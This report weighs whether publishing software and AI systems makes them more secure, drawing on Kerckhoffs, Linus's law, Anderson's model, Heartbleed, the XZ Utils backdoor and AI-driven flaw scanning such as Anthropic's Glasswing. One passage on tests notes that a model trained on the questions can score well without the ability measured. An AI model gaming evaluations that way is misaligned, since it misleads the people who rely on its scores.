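# Open-source release as a security measure for AI systems

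## How publishing a system could make it safer

Open-source software is software whose source code, the human-readable instructions a program is built from, anyone may read, use, change and share. The operating system Linux is the best-known example. Advocates of open source have long argued that it makes software more secure, because people outside the organisation that wrote it can find flaws and get them fixed. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and many of their critics, now make the same argument for publishing the parts of an AI system. Opponents reply that publication also lets attackers look for flaws.

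### What an AI developer can publish

An AI system has more parts than an ordinary program, and a developer can publish some of them while holding back the rest. A chatbot runs on a model, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of learned numbers called weights. Ordinary software carries messages to and from the model. Most developers also give the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that it receives before the user's message. Other parts include the data used to train the model and the developer's evaluations, which test what the system can do or how it behaves.

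| Published material | What an outsider can check | What stays out of view |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | How the software handles passwords, permissions and incoming data | How the model behaves |
| Weights | How the model responds to any input, with no developer setting limits | Why it responds that way, since the numbers are hard to interpret |
| Training data | Whether the data include private records, skewed samples or the answers to later tests | What the model absorbed from them |
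| System prompt | What the developer told the model to do | Whether the model obeys |
| Evaluation code | Whether the tasks and scoring rules measure what their makers say they measure | Dangers for which nobody wrote a test |
| Evaluation results | Whether the developer's public statements match its own scores | Whether the scores are right, unless the code and the model are available too |

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Companies often call such models open source even when the training data and training code stay private. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) reports that experts disagree sharply about what "open-source AI" means, and that there is little consensus on which kinds of access are necessary or sufficient for understanding a model. So a reader who knows only that a system is "open" knows very little about which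 row of the table applies.

### Trusted systems and systems that deserve trust

People trust a system when they rely on it. Whether it deserves that trust is a separate question, which depends on how it holds up under error and attack. Most people who type a card number into a web form have never examined the encryption that protects it. As Hall and colleagues point out, their trust comes indirectly, through things like certification, testing and professional norms. Publication can increase this indirect trust before it makes the system more trustworthy, because a company looks candid as soon as it posts its code, even though nobody outside has read it yet.

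Hoepman and Jacobs (2007), in *Increased Security Through Open Source*, make the distinction more exact by defining "security" as the number and severity of a system's vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can use), "exposure" as the likelihood of a successful attack, and "risk" as that likelihood combined with the damage an attack would do. By these definitions, publishing source code doesn't change security, because it adds no flaws. Exposure probably rises at first, because the existing flaws become easier to see. The immediate benefit is that outsiders can estimate the exposure for themselves. With closed software, the perceived exposure may stay low while the actual exposure rises, as attackers find flaws and keep them secret.

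### Kerckhoffs's principle

The older of the two classic arguments for openness comes from military ciphers. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a cipher that an army could use for years. The second and best known is that the cipher has to work without secrecy, so that an enemy could steal it "without causing trouble" (English version from Petitcolas, 2023, *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*).

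Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should not depend on keeping its material part (the tables, code books and mechanical devices) secret. Only the key, a short piece of information that the correspondents agree on and can change at will, stays secret. An army has to give its cipher to many officers, any of whom may lose it in battle, so a cipher that depends on hidden apparatus can fail without any betrayal. Petitcolas concludes more generally that every secret is a potential point of breakage, so designers should keep secrets few and easy to replace. The mathematician Claude Shannon later summarized the principle as "the enemy knows the system".

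Strictly, this rule only tells designers to assume that an attacker has the plans, so they can follow it without publishing anything. A developer could also build a system that meets this standard and keep it secret as an extra obstacle. Hall and colleagues concede that this may make an attacker's work harder, but they object to relying on secrecy as the main protection. By that standard, a chatbot whose safeguards hold only while its system prompt stays hidden is badly designed, whether or not the prompt ever leaks.

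Kerckhoffs went on to argue for openness itself, on different grounds. He wanted the army to accept only a method that its schools could teach openly and that neighbouring countries could copy. He thought officers who had studied how ciphers are broken would stop making the mistakes that reveal the keys of good ones.

Hoepman and Jacobs argue that the principle applies to code as well as design. They observe that in 1883 a design and its implementation were nearly the same thing, whereas modern programs are so complex that even a sound design usually comes with faulty code. Open code lets several independent teams assess a system, lets users repair flaws without waiting for the vendor, and makes programmers ashamed to do sloppy work. They cite evidence that fixes for open software appear almost twice as fast as fixes for closed software. They add that closed code tends to leak. When parts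 of the source of Microsoft's Windows NT became public, an attack based on it followed within days. The example also suggests that secrecy had been holding some attackers back. Their argument covers only software on general-purpose computers, which owners can update, and excludes embedded devices, where repairs are hard to deliver.

### Linus's law and the missing readers

The second argument is that more people can find and fix a published system's flaws. In the late 1990s, the programmer Eric Raymond tried to explain why Linux, which volunteers built in public with very frequent releases, worked so well. In *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of his essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, he proposed that with enough testers and co-developers "almost every problem will be characterized quickly and the fix obvious to someone". The short version, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow",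 became a slogan. Raymond named it Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux.

Raymond thought that having a variety of users helps expose flaws. Each new user puts different demands on the program and brings different tools, so a flaw that its author finds hard to track down may be obvious to somebody else. The searchers hardly need to coordinate with one another, so adding more of them creates little extra work. Torvalds corrected one detail, telling Raymond that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands it, and that finding it is the harder part.

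Microsoft's blog post *Linus's Law aka Many Eyes Make All Bugs Shallow* (2006) points out that the longer statement of the law mentions testers and developers but not reading code, though the slogan alone suggests a crowd of readers. In that sense, a closed product with a million trial users also has many eyes on it. The post also objects to the security version of the law on the grounds that code can be open to inspection and still go uninspected. Microsoft had closed products to defend, but both points are correct.

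Robert Glass, a software engineer, listed Linus's law among the fallacies in his 2003 book *Facts and Fallacies of Software Engineering*. He argued that each added reviewer finds fewer new bugs than the last, that adding reviewers stops being useful somewhere between two and four, and that nobody had produced evidence for the law. Petersen, in a 2007 review of the book, stresses that Glass did not claim that open software is either worse or better than closed software. Some evidence for the law has appeared since. In 2020, Idan Amit and Dror Feitelson compared popular and less popular public projects from the same organisations and found that the popular ones devoted a larger share of their changes to fixing bugs (27% larger in Google's case). This fits Raymond's original claim about users and co-developers. It is little evidence about people who read the code, and none about closed software,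 because every project in the comparison was public.

Security flaws are harder to find than ordinary bugs. A user who runs into a crash may report it, but a vulnerability can go unnoticed by everyone except someone trained to look for it. *Given Enough Money, All Bugs Are Shallow*, a post on the programming blog Coding Horror, says only "a tiny fraction" of programmers could audit someone else's code effectively. Marcus Ranum, a security specialist, once released a toolkit for building firewalls, which filter network traffic. More than 2,000 sites used it at one time, but only ten people sent him comments or fixes.

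### Anderson's symmetry argument

Both arguments are based on what defenders gain from openness. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, also considered what attackers gain, and argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that under idealised assumptions openness helps attack and defence equally.

Anderson borrowed a model from the study of software reliability. If random testing triggers a given flaw ε times an hour, the chance that the flaw is still undiscovered after t hours is e^(−εt). A flaw that shows up every ten minutes is found almost at once, one that shows up every 42 minutes is found a little later, and a long tail of rare flaws remains. *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent* (2005), a fuller version of the argument, shows that in a well-tested program the density of flaws with rate ε is close to K/ε, where K is a constant that reflects the code's initial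 quality. Each surviving flaw adds ε to the overall failure rate, and summing ε × (K/ε) × e^(−εt) over all values of ε gives K/t. Doubling the testing time therefore only halves the failure rate.

If hiding the source code makes every flaw λ times harder to find, an attacker who arrives after t hours of testing with the source succeeds at the rate K/(λt). But if the honest testers also worked without the source, their t hours were worth only t/λ. The two λs then cancel, and the rate is K/t, the same as when the source is public. The testers have removed fewer flaws, so more remain, but the attacker takes longer to find them.

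Anderson lists the conditions the result requires: enough flaws for statistics to work, flaws that are independent and identically distributed, random discovery, and an immediate fix for each flaw found. He never presented it as a description of real software. He compares it to a theorem in economics that every well-behaved auction raises the same revenue under ideal conditions. When governments auctioned radio spectrum, small changes in the rules led to very different revenues. The theorem is useful to them because they can use it to identify which departures from the ideal to examine.

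One departure is that a vendor's testers always have the source code, while outsiders may not. The following example is this report's own and is based on Anderson's formula. The vendor tests for V hours with the source, and honest outsiders test for H hours. Without the source, an honest outsider or an attacker finds only 1/L as much per hour as they would with it.

- If the code is open, all the testing counts in full, and the attacker finds flaws at the rate K/(V + H).
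- If the code is closed, the honest testing is worth V + H/L hours, and the attacker works at 1/L of full speed. The rate is K divided by L × (V + H/L), which is K/(LV + H).

If L = 10, V = 1,000 and, while the code is closed, H = 500, the attacker's rate is K/10,500. If the vendor publishes the code and outsiders still put in only 500 hours, the rate becomes K/1,500, and the attacker finds flaws seven times as fast. Publication makes the system safer only if it draws more than 9,500 honest outside hours, nineteen times as many as before. In general, it has to attract more than (L − 1) × V additional hours, so a vendor that did more careful work in private needs more outside help.

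The result is sensitive to L. Anderson cites an estimate of between 3 and 5 for mature software, and with L = 4 the threshold drops from 9,500 hours to 3,500. The result also weakens when outsiders do nearly all the work. If they put in a million hours either way, the open and closed rates differ by less than one per cent, which is why Anderson thinks a vendor's early tests soon stop mattering. If the vendor does no testing, V is zero and the two rates are identical, as in his theorem.

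The example assumes that K is the same for open and closed code, that an honest outsider with the source is as productive as a member of the vendor's staff, that everyone searches at random, and that every flaw an honest tester finds is fixed at once for every user. The last assumption matters most. If nobody acts on the outsiders' reports, their hours disappear from both formulas, and publication only makes the attacker L times faster.

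Anderson discusses many other ways in which the symmetry breaks. Some favour openness. Programmers may write better code when they expect others to read it, which lowers K, and users of open software may report faults more readily. Vendors of closed products often don't act on reports until publicity forces them to, and one spent an entire grace period arguing internally about which department was to blame. Other effects favour the attacker. When a researcher publishes a new type of attack, anyone can search open code for places where it applies, while finding them in closed code requires laborious experiments. Volunteers mostly fix the faults that irritate them, so an enemy government may study a dull component, such as the driver for a smartcard reader, much more closely than any volunteer will.

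Rare flaws are a problem for defenders whether a system is open or closed. Anderson imagines a system with a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs only one flaw and can expect to find one in about a thousand hours. A defender who searches for a million hours has roughly a one in a thousand chance of having removed that same flaw.

### Five conditions

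These arguments and the objections to them can be turned into five conditions under which publishing a system improves its security.

1. **The flaw shows in what was published.** A reader of source code can find a mishandled password. A reader of a system prompt cannot find a fault in the weights.
2. **Someone able looks.** Permission to inspect is worth nothing until a person with the right skills uses it. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, sat in public code for two years.
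3. **Findings get fixed.** Somebody must receive the report, understand it and repair the fault, and users must then install the repair.
4. **Defenders gain more than attackers.** Publication informs both, and Anderson's model gives no reason to expect that the defenders come out ahead by default.
5. **The published version is the one that runs.** Hoepman and Jacobs list this among the objections to their own case: nothing directly guarantees that the program on a computer matches the source that reviewers read. A user can build the program from source or trust someone else to vouch for it. With a service on a company's own servers, only the second course is open.

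The consequences depend on which condition fails. If nobody with the necessary skill examines the system, honest readers contribute nothing, and the outcome depends on whether attackers were more diligent. If the fourth condition fails, publication leaves users worse off than secrecy would have. If the fifth fails, even an excellent review may concern a different program from the one people use.

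### From computer security to AI

Hall and colleagues make the most direct attempt to apply the security argument to AI. They call their approach "security by transparency", which does not require developers to disclose every detail, and take three habits from it. First, security engineers write down which threats a system resists and which it does not. Hall and colleagues think AI developers have done much more of the first than the second. Second, security researchers invite outsiders to attack a system and have an established way to handle the results, usually telling the developer privately and publishing after a delay that leaves time for a fix. Third, transparent practice supports the public institutions that people depend on when they cannot judge the technology themselves.

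The paper supports the transfer with a historical example. Companies and public bodies once released "anonymised" records, including the viewing histories of Netflix customers, in the belief that removing names protected the people in them. Researchers re-identified individuals and published how they had done it. This open criticism made organisations more cautious, but the records already released could not be recalled. The paper doesn't measure whether published AI systems end up with fewer flaws than unpublished ones, so it gives a reason to expect a benefit but no estimate of its size.

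It also describes where the analogy weakens. A developer can publish ordinary software without the private data it handles. But a model's behaviour comes from its training data, so publishing enough to explain the behaviour may mean publishing material that the developer has no right to release. It is also less clear whom a researcher should warn. If a model can be made to output private records, the affected parties include its developer, the owner of the records and the people described in them, and their interests may conflict. As of January 2025, the terms of service of many prominent AI tools prohibited or discouraged the research that the second and third conditions depend on.

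The largest difference between AI systems and ordinary software may be how hard their flaws are to fix. Hall and colleagues mention a suggestion by the AI researcher Sam Marks that biosecurity, the prevention of dangerous disease outbreaks, might be a better comparison than computer security, mainly because its weaknesses are similarly hard to fix. If that is right, the usual practice of reporting a flaw privately, patching it and then publishing it loses the patching step, and the case for publishing flaws becomes much weaker.

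Tests raise a problem for which the same paper finds no good counterpart in security research. Developers train and judge AI systems by numerical measures, and when people know which measure is decisive, they have an incentive to raise the score without improving what it is supposed to measure. Outsiders still need to see the measure to judge whether it is any good. Kerckhoffs's remedy was a design that works just as well once the enemy has a copy, but this is hard to apply to a test, because a model that has trained on the questions can score well without the ability they were meant to test.

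## What Heartbleed and XZ Utils showed about open code

Ordinary open-source software has a much longer record than open-source AI, and two of its best-known failures happened under different conditions. Heartbleed, disclosed in 2014, was an accidental flaw in code that few people had time to check. The XZ Utils backdoor, disclosed in 2024, was deliberate, and part of it never appeared in the source code that a reviewer would normally read.

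### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free library (code that other programs build on) that encrypts traffic between web browsers and servers. One of its features lets a computer check that the machine at the other end is still connected. The computer sends a short text and its length, and the other machine sends the text back. OpenSSL didn't check the stated length against the text it received. Anyone could send one letter, give its length as 60,000, and get back the letter plus almost 60,000 characters of whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, which might include passwords and card numbers. According to the software company Synopsys, the Heartbleed flaw was in OpenSSL's code, not in the design of the encryption protocol.

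Robin Seggelmann, then a doctoral student in Germany, wrote the feature in 2011. Stephen Henson, one of OpenSSL's four core developers, reviewed it, missed the mistake and added the code to the public repository on 31 December 2011. The flaw reached users in March 2012 and remained until OpenSSL disclosed and fixed it on 7 April 2014. By then it affected roughly half a million secure web servers, about 17% of those with certificates from trusted authorities. Many of their operators had followed good advice. The blog Cryptography Engineering (2014) explained the day after the disclosure that many developers had moved to the affected releases because security professionals had been urging them to adopt newer versions of the encryption protocol.

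Two groups found Heartbleed independently. Neel Mehta, of Google's security team, reported it to OpenSSL on 1 April 2014. In an interview that Kogonuso (2014) reposted, Mehta recalled that people seemed to be finding flaws in this kind of software faster and faster, so he went looking himself. Engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, found it while adding a feature to their test suite, according to Business Insider's *How A Group Of Engineers Uncovered The Biggest Bug*. Such suites send messages to a running program and check the replies, so Codenomicon's could have caught the same flaw in a closed product.

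The OpenSSL project received about $2,000 a year in donations. Henson, the only person working on it full time, earned around $20,000 a year and approved well over half of the changes to a program of more than 450,000 lines. A foundation set up to sell consulting brought in less than $1 million a year, mostly for adding features clients wanted rather than maintaining old code. Eric Raymond, who had coined Linus's law, told an interviewer that in this case "there weren't any eyeballs".

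That is slightly too strong, because Henson did review the code. But even Robert Glass, the critic of Linus's law, would have wanted more than one reviewer. Schneier (2020) points out in *Open Source Does Not Equal Secure* that open code is available for review but may not have been reviewed. Security researchers are busy, and in 1999 he wrote that he could name a dozen open security libraries that nobody had ever evaluated, whereas many good engineers had examined the security code in Linux.

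The first of the five conditions held, since anyone could read the code that lacked the check, but the second failed for more than two years. After the flaw was reported, OpenSSL published a fix within a week. This does not show that a closed library would have done better. A vendor with paying customers might have hired more reviewers, or might have spent the money on features, as OpenSSL's consulting clients did.

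The companies that depended on OpenSSL treated the problem as a lack of money. On 24 April 2014 the Linux Foundation announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a fund for open projects that much of the internet relies on. Thirteen companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, each pledged $100,000 a year for three years. OpenSSL received the largest grant, $550,000, which was meant to pay two developers to work on it full time. The fund spent another $95,000 on an audit of OpenSSL. It also paid for work on software that synchronizes computers' clocks, on tools that search for flaws automatically, and on reproducible builds, which let people check that a finished program matches its source. OpenSSH, a program that administrators use to log in to remote machines, received $50,000. Ten years later an attacker tried to break into OpenSSH through XZ Utils, a small compression library that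 the fund had not supported.

### XZ Utils

That library belongs to XZ Utils, a set of tools for making files smaller. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs from public emails and code changes how someone using the name Jia Tan took over much of his role.

Tan sent a first, harmless patch in October 2021 and followed it with more useful work. In April 2022 a "Jigar Kumar" began complaining on the project's mailing list that Tan's patches were not being accepted, although Collin had already accepted four. A "Dennis Ens" joined in the next month. In June Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited his "ability to care" and that he was not paid for the work. Ens expressed sympathy and suggested that he hand over the project. Many of the email addresses used to complain appear nowhere else on the internet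 and were probably fakes created to put pressure on Collin.

It worked, and by the end of 2022 Tan could add code without anyone's approval. Tan published a release in March 2023 and days later arranged to receive the project's bug reports from a Google service that automatically tests open projects. According to a University of Calgary course blog, Collin and Tan made 96% of all the changes in the project's history. Tan was an attacker, which left Collin as the only other regular reader of the code.

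On 23 February 2024 Tan added compressed files to the repository, supposedly for testing, with malicious code hidden inside. Such files can't be read as source code, and a note written long before Tan arrived explained that developers had made many of them by hand. The next day Tan published version 5.6.0 as a release package, the bundle from which Linux distributions such as Debian and Fedora build the program. The package contained an altered build script that was not in the repository, so looking at the repository "doesn't reveal anything amiss", as Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) put it. When a distribution built the program, the script extracted the hidden code and inserted it into the library. Release packages usually contain extra build files, so the added script did not look strange.

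OpenSSH does not use XZ Utils itself, but Debian and several other distributions had modified OpenSSH to work with another component, which loads the XZ compression library. The backdoor reached the login program this way and would have let the attacker run commands on a machine without logging in.

Andres Freund, a software engineer, noticed that logins on his Debian test machines were using too much processing power. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported that a failed login took 0.3 seconds with the old library and 0.8 seconds with the new one. He had also seen errors from a tool that checks how programs use memory. Tan had already released version 5.6.1 to stop those errors. Freund, who stressed that he was not a security researcher, traced the delay to the library and found the extra script by comparing the package with the repository.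 He warned Debian privately on 28 March, and Debian withdrew the library the same day. He warned the public on 29 March, before the backdoor had spread far beyond pre-release versions.

Openness helped both the attacker and the defenders, at different stages. Tan got in through open participation, because the project accepted help from a stranger. Open code doesn't require this, since a project can publish every line and still take changes only from people it has vetted. Published source did little to expose the backdoor, because the readable part was missing from the repository and the rest was in files that nobody could read. Of the five conditions, the first failed in part and the fifth failed completely. GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) had already warned that attackers who expect careful review of the source often tamper with software where it is distributed.

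A user of closed software could also have noticed the delay that Freund noticed, but because XZ Utils was open, he could examine the package, the repository and the record of who had changed what. Within a day, other people had isolated the malicious code and written a script to detect it. A customer who finds a closed product slow usually has to ask its maker. Here one of the makers was the attacker, and Freund deliberately did not report the problem to the project. The case is weak evidence that open projects catch backdoors in general, because a better-written backdoor might have caused no delay, and those that nobody finds are never recorded.

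### How long flaws survive in open code

Accidents like Heartbleed are much more common than attacks like the one on XZ Utils. GitHub, which hosts a large share of the world's open projects, examined a sample of 521 security advisories and classed the flaws in 17% of them as explicitly malicious. These flaws were mostly in packages that few people used and accounted for only 0.2% of the alerts GitHub sent to developers.

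Several studies measure how long ordinary mistakes last. Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), chose OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long made security a priority. If flaws lasted a long time there, they would presumably last at least as long elsewhere. They collected 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years and searched old versions of the code to find when each one had entered. Of these, 87 were already present when that period began, and half of those took at least 2.6 years to be found. The true figure must be higher, because some flaws were still undiscovered when the period ended.

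The same data also show progress, as the number of older flaws reported fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. The drop matters because Rescorla's earlier *Is finding security holes a good idea?* could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, which would mean that years of finding and fixing flaws had hardly reduced the number left. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, later extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. It concluded that OpenBSD and Firefox had both become more secure, although today's developers did not necessarily write safer code than their predecessors.

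GitHub's figures cover far more projects in less detail. GitHub estimated from over 45,000 active repositories that a vulnerability typically goes unnoticed for 218 weeks, just over four years. Developers then need 4.4 weeks to produce a fix, and another ten weeks pass before an alert goes out. The 218-week figure is probably too high. Advisories often list every version before the repaired one as affected, and GitHub dated each flaw from the oldest version listed, even when the mistake was introduced later. GitHub's figure of one week for the typical time to install a fix is too low, because it describes only the fastest quarter of the projects that updated. Across all projects, developers had resolved about 30% of alerts a month after receiving them.

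*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) used a more careful method and got a similar number. It estimated when each flaw had entered the code from the history of the repaired lines, and checked the method against 1,171 vulnerabilities of known origin. Across 5,914 vulnerabilities in eleven open projects, the average lifetime was about four years, ranging from about two in Chromium, the code behind Google's Chrome browser, to about seven in OpenSSL. The average age of the flaws developers fixed rose over time, largely because the code as a whole was getting older. All these measurements predate the AI tools that now find flaws in large numbers, so lifetimes may be changing.

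Repair is often slow as well. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) collects earlier findings on delays. In an analysis of 3,094 vulnerabilities, 26.4% had no patch 30 days after disclosure. Among 1,396 reported flaws in Python packages, about 41% were fixed only after they became public, with a median delay of two months. During these delays, attackers could read both the description of the flaw and the code that contained it.

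### Open and closed software compared

The four-year figure doesn't show how closed software compares. Schryen (2011), in *Is Open Source Security a Myth?*, compared the two directly. He matched eight widely used open packages with nine closed ones by function, such as Firefox with Internet Explorer and the Apache web server with Microsoft's. He took their published vulnerabilities from the US government's database in January 2009 and searched vendors' notices and other sources for patches.

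| Median across packages | Open | Closed | Statistical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of published flaws (0 to 10) | 5.7 | 6.8 | p = 0.11 |
| Share of flaws rated highly severe | 30.3% | 45.9% | p = 0.06 |
| Share of flaws still unpatched | 17.6% | 30.4% | None reported |

Open software did better in every row, but neither test reached the usual significance threshold of p = 0.05, and Schryen concluded that open and closed software do not differ significantly. With so few packages, only a large difference could have reached that threshold, so his result is also compatible with a real advantage for open code.

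Schryen's firmer finding is that patching depends heavily on the vendor. Microsoft had left 4% of the flaws in Office 2003 unpatched and 66% of those in Internet Explorer 7. For the open packages, the unpatched share ranged from 5% to 26%, which led him to suggest that open development may prevent "extremely bad" patching. He also found no difference in the rate of flaw reports between open projects that take code from any volunteer and those controlled by a small team. The comparison is old and covers only popular programs, so it is weak evidence about neglected libraries like the one Collin maintained.

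Schryen's browser figures also show why counting reported flaws can't settle the question. Firefox 2 and Internet Explorer 7 came out within a week of each other. By early 2009 the database listed 167 flaws for Firefox and 74 for Internet Explorer, but Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had left 34 of its flaws unpatched and Microsoft had left 49. An attacker relying on published flaws therefore had more to use against Internet Explorer, even though Firefox had more than twice as many reported.

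The number of flaws reported in a program depends on how hard people search as well as on how many flaws it has. Suppose an open program and a closed one each contain 100 flaws, and searchers find and fix 40 in the open program and 10 in the closed one. The open program then has four times as many reports but a third fewer flaws left. If it had started with 400 flaws, the same 40 reports would leave it with 360, compared with 90 in the closed program. Ozment and Schechter note that vulnerability reports do not record how many people searched, for how long or with what skill. In their data, one of the highest densities of reported flaws was in an OpenBSD version that had just added OpenSSL and another security component, and these additions probably attracted extra attention.

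Counts of flaws also depend on what developers choose to announce. Alexopoulos and colleagues note that vendors sometimes fix flaws without disclosing them, more often in proprietary software. Open projects do this too, as when OpenBSD's developers fixed many flaws in an early audit without reporting them. GitHub gives the same warning about packages for Microsoft's .NET platform, which had the fewest advisories of the six collections GitHub studied but also the poorest records.

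Measuring lifetimes avoids some of this, because the age of a flaw depends less on how many people are searching. But a program with short-lived flaws is not necessarily safe. Shi and colleagues found that flaws lasted less time in Firefox than in OpenBSD, but Firefox had almost ten times as many for its size. The method also requires a full history of changes to the code, which closed vendors rarely release. Ozment and Schechter chose OpenBSD partly because that history was public.

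They suggest that the cost of finding a new flaw might be a better measure than the number of flaws reported. Schechter had earlier proposed a market in undiscovered vulnerabilities, where the price would approximate the labour needed to find one. A higher price would indicate that flaws were harder to find, whether the product was open or closed. Several organisations were already buying flaws in 2006, but they kept their prices secret.

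## Cal.com, Discourse and AI that finds software flaws

By early 2026 AI models could search a large program for vulnerabilities in hours, and attackers could use them as easily as defenders. That April Cal.com, which makes software for booking appointments, closed its source code after five years of publishing it. Discourse, which makes software for online forums, replied that it would keep its code open. Both companies run services that hold customers' data. They agreed that AI had made flaws much easier to find but disagreed about whether public code now helps attackers more than it helps defenders.

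### Cal.com's decision

In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, Pumfleet argued on the company's behalf that breaking into an application used to take a skilled person a lot of time, and that nobody had the patience to check everything. Because AI can work through public code systematically, Pumfleet wrote, publishing it is increasingly like giving attackers "the blueprints to the vault". Pumfleet's example was a 27-year-old flaw that AI had found in the BSD kernel, the core of a family of operating systems that includes OpenBSD. Cal.com had also tried the new AI security products, but each reported different flaws, so the company could not reliably tell what was secure.

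Pumfleet conceded that closing the code is "not a perfect solution" and hoped to reopen it one day. Cal.com also left a version called Cal.diy open for hobbyists and developers, under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change it. By then, Cal.com had rewritten major parts of the code that runs its commercial service, including authentication (how the software checks who a user is) and data handling, so that code differed greatly from Cal.diy.

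Reviewers and attackers who read Cal.diy therefore learn little about the parts of the commercial service where a flaw would do the most harm. Cal.com closed its code to keep those parts from attackers. But any code the two versions still share remains readable, and the company can't recall the copies people made over five years, so closing the source mainly protects what the company has written or rewritten in private.

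### Discourse's reply

Discourse had published its code for 13 years, and more than 22,000 communities use its software. The company agreed that the threat was real but argued that hiding the code is a weak defence for an online service. A web application sends much of its code to the user's browser on every visit, and AI can study that code, test the running service from outside and analyse compiled programs without the source. Closing the repository hides some of what happens on the server, but it also leaves the company's own staff as the only defenders who can see all the code.

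According to the reply, Discourse's team runs the latest AI models on its whole codebase for several days in each release cycle. The models go through hundreds of controllers, the parts of the program that handle users' requests, one at a time. For each suspected flaw, an agent has to write a test that demonstrates the problem in a working copy of Discourse. Only flaws confirmed by a test reach a human, usually with a proposed fix. One monthly release contained fixes for 50 security issues found this way.

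According to Discourse, a full scan would cost about $2,000 at retail prices but only about $50 on a subsidised subscription, compared with the tens of thousands of dollars it had spent on outside security scans a year earlier. The company had also paused cash rewards for people who reported flaws, because AI had led to so many reports that it was hard to pay for them fairly.

Discourse suspected that Cal.com had other reasons. It called security "a convenient frame" for business decisions, though it did not accuse the company of bad faith. It said that competitors can copy open code and sell the same service at half the price, that contributors argue with decisions, and that investors ask why the company is giving its product away. Discourse offered no evidence for this from inside Cal.com. Cal.diy counts slightly against the suspicion, since competitors may copy it, although Cal.com kept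 back the code they would most want. Discourse also has a commercial interest, because it sells hosting for open software.

The 50 fixes are good evidence for AI scanning but weak evidence for openness, because they came from the company's own scans, which a closed company can run just as well on private code. Anthropic, whose AI models many defenders use, reported in May 2026 that a release from the security vendor Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches. Any advantage specific to open code has to come from outsiders, and Discourse did not say how many flaws outsiders had found with AI.

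Discourse's argument about attackers is also weaker than it looks. In Anderson's terms, the two companies disagree about how much harder a flaw is to find without the source, and neither gave a figure. Discourse said that its reward programme works better because researchers can read the code rather than reconstruct it. If so, public code saves attackers the same work.

### What Mythos found in open projects

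The 27-year-old flaw was an early discovery by Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open projects access to the model so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open projects. The published results include flaws in the Linux kernel, the PostgreSQL database and OpenSSL, the library that had contained Heartbleed. Another flaw, in the encryption library wolfSSL, allowed someone to forge the certificates that identify websites. Techzine reported that billions of devices use wolfSSL.

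These were some of the most closely watched open programs in the world, so the results confirm that a mistake in public code can go unnoticed for decades. They also support Cal.com's fear that AI will find such mistakes. But a defender found these flaws first, because Anthropic had restricted access to the model. That head start may be short. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who once led the security team for Google's programming language Go, expected open models to catch up within one to three months. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports similar doubts from six authors writing for the Association for Computing Machinery, who note that general-purpose models keep getting stronger.

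Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the software flaws it has found. Before a project has fixed a flaw, the ledger shows little more than a cryptographic fingerprint of the report. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody has altered them.

The ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 of them as fixed. According to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the projects, had not yet reported 193 and had withdrawn 419. The remaining 1,654 were duplicates.

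That count of 217 understates the repairs. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared it with the 629 patched flaws, out of 5,087 reported, on the dashboard that Anthropic (2026) publishes beside the ledger. The 217 are marked "fixed" in the ledger, while the 629 include every flaw for which a project has released a fix, even if the project never answered the report. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ended its criticism with an advertisement for its own products.

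Even the higher figure is only 12% of the flaws reported. But many of the reports were recent. By VulnCheck's figures, more than three-fifths of the ledger's entries had been there for less than two months. A message on Openwall's security mailing list (2026) quotes the dashboard from 22 May, when projects had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%. By November the patched share had doubled, but the number of unpatched reported flaws had tripled, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500.

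The dashboard also gives a "true positive rate" of 94.2% for the 6,376 findings, out of 37,966 candidates, that outside security firms had checked. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the rate counts as true positives both duplicates and real bugs that a project does not intend to fix. It therefore measures how often the model found a genuine bug, not how often it found a new flaw that somebody needs to repair.

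Attackers seem to have made little use of these flaws so far. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in CVE, the main public list of known vulnerabilities, to Anthropic's work and found evidence that attackers had exploited two of them. This is somewhat reassuring about flaws that a defender found and reported privately, but much less so about flaws that attackers find with their own tools and keep secret.

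### The load on maintainers

These reports go to maintainers, who run an open project and decide what goes into it. Many maintainers are unpaid. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) describes how their problem changed. In January 2026 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, stopped paying for reports because so many were worthless AI output. After models improved in the spring, maintainers had more trouble keeping up with the reports that deserved attention. OpenSSL's security inbox went from about nine messages a month to about 70.

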